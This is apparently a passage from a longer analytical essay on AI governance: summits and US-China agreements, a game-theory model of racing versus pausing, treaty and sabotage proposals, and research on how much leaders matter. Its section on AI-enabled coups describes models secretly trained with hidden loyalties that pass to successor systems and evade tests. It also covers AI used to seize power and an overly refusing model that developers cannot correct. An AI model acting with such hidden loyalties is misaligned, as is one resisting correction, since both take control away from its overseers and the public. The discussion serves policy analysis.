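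Companies' positions on binding rules reveal their intentions better than their warnings do, because a rule that applied to everyone would remove most of the excuse that competition forces them to take risks. Anthropic supported all three state laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, though critics say it tried to weaken two of them before they passed. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI if the United States stops.

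## Advanced AI: attempts at agreement between states

One AI company can do little about rivals in other countries, but governments could agree to restrain AI together. Since 2023 they have agreed on many principles for AI but almost no limits on it.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration about possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Britain and the United States founded institutes to test such models. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such institutes.

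That month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then, and notes that the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the American president changed.

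Later summits paid more attention to economic benefits. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a general declaration that about sixty other countries, including China, accepted. The United States also stayed away in November 2025 when the G20, a group of large economies, met in Johannesburg and called for "human-centered" AI that would help poorer countries develop, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

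Donald Trump and Xi resumed talks in Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site.

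Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. He also said American limits on China's access to advanced chips were tightening (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two governments left the military understanding out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. When Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin during the same visit, China made no commitment about AI in nuclear systems (Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*).

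On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but again gave no details, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. In September he had written in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

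Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the other elements as openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the wrong hands. Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

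Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will adopt the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He admits that the world cannot wait that long to act. The institute plans to publish draft technical standards before this year's summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump expects to meet Xi again there (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

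None of these promises is legally binding, and a G20 compact would not be either. The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest binding rules shared by several states. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most capable models in the EU have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model. The act does not cover military uses, and the EU has much less power over a model that a company keeps off the European market. The Council of Europe, a larger group of states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, but the treaty mainly concerns human rights and democracy, and governments may exempt national security.

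The incident channel could still be useful without binding anyone. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese network in July instead of Hugging Face's, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government, and a quick, credible explanation could have been important. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel would help clear up misunderstandings, but it would not slow either country's AI development.

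### When two rivals would choose to pause

Critics of a moratorium usually say that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that this is not necessarily true. Two of the seven researchers hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all economically important work).

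In their model two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Here s is the chance that a state's own superintelligence would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Each chance is 1 if the state building it pauses and 0.85 if that state races. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. C is the harm each state suffers if either one loses control of its superintelligence. C can be greater than 1, because extinction may be far worse than winning is good.

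Racing is also faster than pausing. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − 0.85)/σ and σ is technological uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, being the only one to race raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 82%.

Each state can now compare its two options. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let s be the racing value of 0.85. Pausing pays if

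- C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1, when the rival pauses;
- C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1, when the rival races.

For equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), a state should match a rival's pause if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it should pause alone only if losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. These two thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The table shows where each world occurs for equal states, and for states where the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

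| World | What the states do | C, equal states | C, lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the subversion world, if the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and pauses while the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner still does better to pause, because this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

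Lower stakes make pausing easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less certain to win the race.

### What the 15% assumption does

The 15% chance of catastrophe is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. But between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to comparably severe outcomes, and in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which might be larger or smaller.

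The next table applies the formulas to equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last two columns fix the speed advantage of racing at its value for a 15% risk.

| Risk from racing | Rival pauses: pause if C exceeds | Rival races: pause if C exceeds | Rival pauses, speed fixed | Rival races, speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

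A higher risk makes it easier to justify matching a rival's pause but, in the original model, harder to justify pausing alone. The model ties speed to risk, so a more reckless rival is also faster. A state that pauses alone has a 38% chance of winning when racing carries a 5% risk, but only a 5% chance when racing carries a 30% risk. At the higher risk, its restraint prevents very little, because the rival will probably win and cause the catastrophe anyway.

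If racing gives the same speed advantage at every level of risk, a higher risk favours pausing in both cases. But under this assumption, a government that puts the risk at 5% has much less reason to pause than it does in the original model. Nobody knows how closely speed and risk are related in practice.

The required values of C are less extreme than they look. With W = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a threshold of 1.6 means that a catastrophe must be 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Anyone who thinks human extinction is vastly worse than living under a foreign power would easily meet that threshold. A leader who regards the two as almost equally bad would not, and leaders in a bitter rivalry may well hold that view.

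In this model, a state that pauses still has a chance of winning, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. The model therefore describes two countries that slow down until they have solved the safety problem, and hardly applies to a ban on a technology that nobody can make safe. It also has no outcome in which neither state succeeds, although σ is supposed to reflect doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each state chooses only once and that the model leaves out the possibility that leaders facing an election will not act in their country's long-term interest.

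Their claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely depends on governments taking the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, polls and the summits since Bletchley. The American record is less encouraging. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press. Burnham's proposal and Trump's remark about guardrails came after the model and fit it better, but so far neither has required any country to give anything up.

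The model's most useful result is probably the size of the "trust world", in which each state would pause if it were confident that the other had paused too. This is the situation when the two states are close rivals and the technology is dangerous. An agreement between them would then need good inspection more than penalties.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, signed the statement. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

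Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, drafted a treaty the following month. It would ban using more than 10^24 calculations to train a model, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Owners of any computer cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would also have to place it under international monitoring.

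These two limits work together. An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so sixteen of them would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the training limit. A cheat would need many more chips, and chips are easier to track than germs. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the data centres that house them in large numbers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

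In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, countries have no good substitute for them, and economic and military pressures both favour faster development. These are serious obstacles, but two others Dasdan lists, low barriers to entry and the impossibility of verification, seem exaggerated for models that cost billions of dollars to train.

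Better algorithms are a greater threat to such a treaty. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need 1/64 as many after four years, and clusters too small to monitor could eventually train it. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. Inspectors would then have to judge what scientists are working on, which was also the hardest part of verifying the ban on biological weapons.

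Opponents also say a ban would help China. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States paused alone. This is a strong argument against pausing alone but not against a treaty that China has joined and inspectors can check, though getting both governments to sign such a treaty is the harder problem.

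### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through superintelligence. It would spy on the rival's projects and sabotage any that came close to superintelligence, first through covert interference with training and then through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

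Governments would not have to trust each other to deter the building of superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and they already have spies and hackers. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one important way, because a country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, when there is little doubt that the attack happened. Sabotage would have to come before superintelligence exists, based on secret and ambiguous evidence.

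Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is close to superintelligence in 5% of years. Intelligence agencies recognise this 80% of the time, and in the other years they raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

Seven in ten attacks would hit a project that was not close to success, and the victim might have nuclear weapons. Waiting for better evidence would reduce mistaken attacks but increase the chance of acting too late, especially if a company is using a model internally that outsiders have never seen. Sabotage is also less effective against projects spread across many sites, so the threat of it gives companies a reason to disperse or hide the computers that a treaty would need to count.

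Fear of sabotage might lead governments to negotiate. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to say clearly which projects would provoke a response, and wanted spare data centres built far from cities. Wang, one of the co-authors, seems to have limited confidence in the outcome. According to VOA, he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

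### One project or many

A joint international project would replace the race with a single laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match humans at most kinds of work. Supporters often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but CERN has no monopoly on particle physics. If countries could keep their own AI programmes, the joint project would be one more competitor.

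If the project had a monopoly, the proposal would resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946 and have some of the same problems. Governments would have to give up their own programmes and agree on who appoints the managers, who may use the results and what happens if a member seizes the computers. The United States would be sharing its current lead. Such a project could move slowly without being overtaken, but if its staff made a basic mistake about safety, there would be no rival researchers to notice it.

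The opposite approach is to let AI spread while strengthening society's defences. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and early detection of disease. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that trying to keep AI in a few hands would create single points of failure, and that building resilience would be safer. Widely available AI helps a small hospital or a poor country find weaknesses in its own software before an attacker does.

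But defenders have to protect every target an attacker might choose. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The unilateralist's curse also applies when there are many independent users. Diffusion is therefore a much better policy for AI that helps with ordinary crime than for AI that could help one person start a pandemic.

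Whether one AI project is safer than many depends on both the risk of recklessness and the risk that the people in control seize power. Suppose each project independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through recklessness. The risk is then 2% with one project and about 18% with ten. Suppose also that, with ten projects, there is a 1% total chance that the people controlling a project use it to take over their country or the world. The combined risk with ten projects is then about 19%, so a single project is safer only if the chance that its controllers seize power is below about 17%. These inputs are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

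Having fewer projects makes inspection easier, as well as protecting the models from theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the American government would end up running a single project, partly to keep the technology from Chinese spies. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, concluded that Western countries probably should not merge their projects. They were unsure whether merging would improve security or reduce racing, since China might respond by trying harder. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, because it would remove the competition for customers and staff that limits what each company can do.

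### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden examine the danger of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025. They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 opponents of Mikhail Gorbachev sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need their consent.

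Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI could make this possible:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems designed to obey the leader personally, even when an order is illegal.
- Someone inside a company could secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty, including to systems that the government later bought for its armed forces.
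- A few people could have sole access to far more capable AI than anyone else. They could use millions of copies to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military computers or manipulate public opinion.

The leader of an AI company and the head of a government could use these methods separately or together. An elected leader could also proceed gradually, using AI to monitor opponents and weaken courts without a visible coup.

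They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and publish what their strongest internal systems can do. They also recommend that governments require military AI to obey the law and make sure no single official controls it. Finally, they recommend that courts and legislatures have capable AI of their own to keep up with the executive.

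This analysis covers what might become possible rather than what has happened. People still operate most weapons, so a purely military takeover by AI would require far more automation than any country has today. Existing tests may not detect a loyalty that affects a model's behavior only in rare circumstances. If a model is trained to refuse illegal orders, somebody has to decide what is illegal, quickly and often with poor information, as American officers would have to if the president ordered a nuclear strike. A model that refuses too readily would also be dangerous, because its developers could lose the ability to correct it.

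The recommendations are still worthwhile, because most of them do not depend on the number of AI projects in a country. Divided control matters more than the number of projects, though having several makes it easier to preserve. A country could divide control of a single project among several institutions. Having five projects might not prevent a coup if all five sold obedient systems to the same president.

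### Michael Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped establish the field of quantum computing, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong danger. In an April 2025 essay, he argued that superintelligence would be dangerous mainly because a deep understanding of the world gives power. An AI that understood biology well enough to cure most diseases could probably also design terrible weapons. People could use its discoveries to cause a catastrophe even if the AI stayed under human control. Some of those discoveries might be cheap and simple enough for almost anyone to apply.

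Nielsen also doubts that alignment work reduces the danger overall. Reliable models are more useful, so they attract customers and investment, which fund more capable models. He therefore thinks that researchers who make today's systems follow instructions reliably may speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

His argument counts against both sides of the dispute over whether to concentrate control of superintelligence, because a small group might misuse it and some people in a large group certainly would. An agreement between governments would not be enough either if it covered only who should build superintelligence and how to keep it obedient.

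Nielsen's argument is strongest if attack turns out to be much easier than defence. If an AI that can design a virus can also design a vaccine and get it to people in time, more understanding might make the world safer on balance. Nobody can test in advance whether defence will keep up with attack. Alignment also matters more than his argument suggests, because a superintelligence with its own aims would add to the dangers he describes. But he is right that solving alignment would leave the political problem in place, since the AI would then do what its owner wanted.

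## How much individual leaders matter: evidence from many countries

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, twenty months into the talks to end the Korean War. Within two weeks the new Soviet leaders decided to seek peace, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. Stalin may well have been prolonging the war. But the United States also had a new president that year, Dwight Eisenhower, who hinted that he might use nuclear weapons, and both sides were tired of fighting. We can't observe how 1953 would have gone if Stalin had lived, so it is hard to tell how much his death mattered. The same problem applies to Kennedy's role in the missile crisis and Gorbachev's in the 1980s.

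Conditions in a country affect who leads it, so comparing many countries does not by itself show how much leaders matter. Voters tend to re-elect governments during a boom, and coups are less common when the economy is growing fast. A country that replaces its leader in a crisis and then recovers might have recovered anyway.

### Deaths in office as a natural experiment

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may be reacting to events in the country. They had enough economic data for 57 of the rest. Heart disease was the most common cause of death. Among the accidents, an Australian prime minister drowned while diving and a Sri Lankan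 one died after falling from a horse. Because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy, if growth then changes for several years, the change of leader is the likely cause.

For each death, Jones and Olken subtracted average growth in the five years before it from average growth in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether these changes were larger than usual. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5 by chance alone. Let θ be the effect on growth of having a leader who is one standard deviation better. If each new leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, changing leaders adds 2θ² to the variance. The ratio of the actual variance to the variance expected by chance is then

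J = 1 + 5θ²/σ².

Jones and Olken found that J was 1.312. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so

θ = 6 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year.

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year makes a country about 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The changes in growth went in both directions and averaged almost exactly zero. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death.

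Chance alone would produce a J this large about 6% of the time, which is borderline evidence by the usual standards. In a second test, which ranked each change against others in the same country's history, the figure was below 2%. Jones and Olken also repeated the calculation for dates five and six years earlier, when no leader had died, and found nothing unusual.

The effect came mainly from autocracies. The table covers the 51 leaders whose countries had a rating for democracy.

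| Leaders | Deaths | J | Effect of one standard deviation in quality | Chance of so large a J if leaders don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.621 | 2.1 points a year | 2% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.000 | None detected | 46% |

Among the autocrats, the change was clearest for the nine who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken found no change for the fifteen whose countries had parties. They see this as support for the sociologist Max Weber, who thought individuals matter most where institutions are too weak to restrain them. But the groups are small. With 22 deaths, J would fall between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95% of samples even if leaders made no difference, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in democracies.

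Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict after these deaths and found none. They warn that wars are too rare for a sample of 57 deaths to show much about them.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

The same two economists studied war again in a 2009 article on assassinations. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Although attempts are not random, luck often determines whether they succeed. In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. The economists therefore compared countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where an assassin fired a shot or set off a bomb but the leader survived.

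Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. The results on war were weaker. Successful assassinations seem to have intensified small conflicts and may have shortened large ones, but they had no clear effect on whether a country at peace went to war.

Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts cannot separate the effect of losing a leader from the effects of people's reactions to the attempt. A successful assassination also creates a martyr and an occasion for revenge, while a failed one may provoke a crackdown.

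### Why so few individuals stand out

Evidence that leaders matter on average does not show which ones do. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 affected economic growth. Of the 650 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete data, only about 45 had an effect clearly different from zero.

Random variation in growth makes a leader's effect hard to detect. Suppose that growth varies by about 5 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to the leader, roughly the figure Easterly and Pennings use in their simulations. The average over a five-year term then has a random error of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, which is larger than the 1.5 points that Jones and Olken found for a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality. A longer term reduces this error but makes it harder to separate the leader's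 effect from the country's ordinary growth. Easterly and Pennings found that assuming all leaders were equally good would be more accurate than judging each by average growth.

Some of the leaders who stood out were largely forgotten, but others were famous, such as Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, who had the largest estimated positive effect. General Raoul Cédras, whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, had the worst result. Autocrats were no more common on the list than democrats, because their economies were also more erratic. These estimates do not prove that any particular leader caused the growth, since Easterly and Pennings had no random event for each one.

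Recklessness is probably even harder to recognise from a leader's record. A leader who takes a one-in-ten risk of war will usually avoid war, and will then have the same peaceful record as a cautious leader.

### Which dictatorships start conflicts

The political scientist Jessica Weeks examined whether the people around a dictator can punish a bad decision. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) distinguished three situations. On Wisconsin's *Jessica Weeks* gives the nicknames she used in a later book:

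- In a "machine", civilian party officials can hold the leader to account, and they tend to be wary of using force.
- In a "junta", military officers can do so, but they are readier to see force as a solution.
- A "boss" or "strongman" runs a personalist regime, in which nobody can reliably restrain or remove the leader. People who win such a position also tend to be comfortable with violence.

Weeks found that machines were no more likely than democracies to start military disputes with other countries, while the other types were more aggressive. These disputes include threats and shows of force, so most were far short of war. Earlier work with related data, summarised in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004), had also found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful and personalist ones more prone to conflict. But Brian Lai and Dan Slater argued in 2006 that it matters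 more whether a party or the army runs the country than whether one person dominates it.

None of these studies had an equivalent of the random deaths. A country with dangerous neighbours may be more likely both to accept a strongman and to get into disputes, and violent people may be more likely to win a violent struggle for power. Jeff Colgan and Weeks argued in 2015 that revolutions make conflict more likely by bringing aggressive people to power and by making personalist rule more likely. The higher rate of conflict under strongmen is therefore good evidence that the combination of an aggressive leader and personalist rule is dangerous, but it does not show how much safer the same leader would be if a strong party constrained them.

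### Personalist rulers and the bomb

Researchers had generally found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. In *Making it Personal*, the draft of an article published in 2014, Way and Weeks (2012) suspected that this comparison hid a difference among dictatorships. A personalist ruler may fear both foreign intervention and a strong army, because its generals could stage a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between his senior officers. Nuclear weapons offer protection without giving generals more soldiers, and a personalist ruler can pay for them without persuading anyone else. North Korea continued its nuclear programme while its people starved in the 1990s.

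Way and Weeks tested this using data from 1946 to 2009. They classified regimes mainly by asking eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling committee merely approved the leader's decisions. Stalin and Mao count as personalist rulers under this definition, but Khrushchev does not. Because experts disagree about when some nuclear programmes began, Way and Weeks used two lists of dates.

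| Measure | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes sought the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes compared with others, after adjustment | About 5 times | About 6 times |

The adjusted figures account for a country's income, its military and industrial resources, and how many countries it borders. They exaggerate how often personalist rulers decide to build a bomb, because some of these rulers spent decades trying and failing. Libya's programme, for example, lasted from 1970 to 2003. When Way and Weeks counted only the start of a programme, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start one in a given year. That estimate is imprecise because there were only 15 or 17 starts, depending on the list used.

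The choice of adjustments is also debatable. Way and Weeks left a country's history of conflict out of their main calculations because a personalist ruler may have caused the conflicts. They compare this to studying how education affects pay, where adjusting for people's jobs would hide part of the effect because education helps people get better jobs. But a hostile neighbour could also lead a country both to accept a strongman and to want nuclear weapons, and the number of borders is a crude measure of hostility. The result held when they added measures of rivalry and past disputes, and when they compared different periods within the same country. The link between personalist rule and the pursuit of nuclear weapons therefore seems fairly secure, but there is much more doubt about how far one causes the other.

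### Malevolent people in power

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make a more ambitious argument about leaders' personalities. By malevolent people, they mean those with very high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others without regard for morality
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance
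- psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour
- sadism, pleasure in other people's suffering

Such people often want power more than others, and some of these traits may help them get it. During a violent upheaval, anyone unwilling to betray or kill rivals is at a serious disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have enjoyed the cruelty they ordered. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, which suggests that ideology alone does not explain his crimes.

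The threat to the long-term future comes mainly from technology that could make such a regime permanent. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died of natural causes. A future dictator with AI systems that obeyed every order, or even a way to avoid dying, might never lose power. Althaus and Baumann would count this as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived.

Althaus and Baumann admit that much of the evidence is weak. Historians judge dead leaders' personalities from a distance, and they are more likely to look for signs of cruelty in someone who killed millions. The political disorder that causes atrocities may also help malevolent people become leaders. The leader-death studies partly support Althaus and Baumann by showing that individual autocrats can change a country's course, but they did not measure personality.

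They mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that a clever person cannot cheat. Questionnaires are easy to answer dishonestly. Former colleagues might give better information, although a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day reveal pleasure at another person's pain. Political parties, companies and governments could use the results as they now use security checks. The United States already screens the people who handle its nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, but it does not screen the president, who can order their use.

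Even a good test would flag many people who aren't malevolent if highly malevolent people are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of candidates are malevolent, and that a test flags 90% of them but also 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the people it flagged would be malevolent. A government could also use the test to discredit its opponents, and the leaders who most need testing would probably control who administered it.

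Althaus and Baumann also discuss screening embryos for these traits if parents start to use genetic enhancement. They warn that a dictatorship could use the same methods to select for obedience, and they think it is too early to campaign publicly for the idea. Their political suggestions are more conventional. They recommend preserving democracy and the separation of powers, and reducing instability and extreme partisanship. These political suggestions are also the most convincing, because they do not require anyone to diagnose a politician correctly.

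### How far this applies to reckless leaders

A reckless leader may be generous, honest and horrified by suffering, and a test for sadism would miss such a person. Althaus and Baumann note that the dark traits, especially psychopathy, are associated with extreme risk-taking, so there is some overlap. But they worry less about impulsive people than about those with enough self-control to hide their intentions for years. That makes sense for someone planning a permanent dictatorship, but an impulse lasting a few minutes could be enough for a leader to order a nuclear launch.

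Reckless people may also have an advantage in gaining power. Seizing power is usually a gamble, so many of the people who attempt it overestimate their chances. Some of them succeed by luck, and may then mistake that luck for good judgement. But recklessness is harder to hide than malice, because it leads to visible failures. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because they were tired of what they called his hare-brained schemes, though Stalin's colleagues had been too frightened to try to remove him.

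Requiring a colleague's agreement guards against recklessness better than screening leaders does, because the colleague can refuse an order without knowing whether the leader is overconfident, drunk or badly informed. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination. Their case for dividing power therefore applies well to reckless leaders, unlike their case for screening.

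### Institutions and interests

Other researchers think this attention to personalities is a distraction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) trace the main human-made threats to "Agents of Doom", meaning military-industrial complexes, huge technology companies and powerful states. They criticise researchers who treat dangerous technology as almost inevitable and seldom ask who builds it or profits from it. They cite weather modification as a counterexample to this inevitability. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty banned military use of such methods and seems to have discouraged further research.

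Cremer and Kemp also fear that warnings about extinction will help leaders justify emergency powers. They cite a study which found that disasters of similar severity killed more people where governments used more emergency provisions. They see the American system for launching nuclear weapons as another example, because fear of a sudden attack led a democracy to give one person the power of a monarch. On this account, a dangerous leader can do so much damage because institutions created a post with so much power.

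Their remedy is to let far more people decide which risks are worth taking, for instance through surveys and citizens' assemblies. They give three reasons:

- Everyone bears the risk of extinction, so a small group should not decide for the rest. Cremer and Kemp (2024), a later version of the paper, says that the field's approach serves the interests of elites who are also adding to the danger.
- Groups of people who think differently can make better judgements than a few experts who think alike.
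- Voters can block extreme policies that might kill them. Democracies have largely prevented famines, and Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that they also make war less likely.

Democracies rarely fight each other, but they often fight other countries. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons, but support depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. An assembly that had time to hear opposing arguments might choose differently. It could not meet during a missile attack, but it could decide beforehand whether one person should have the power to strike first.

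Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, argued in 1979 that states in similar positions tend to behave alike, whatever their leaders or governments are like, because no higher authority protects them from one another. Cremer and Kemp do not claim that any other leader would have made the same choices, but Waltz came closer to that view.

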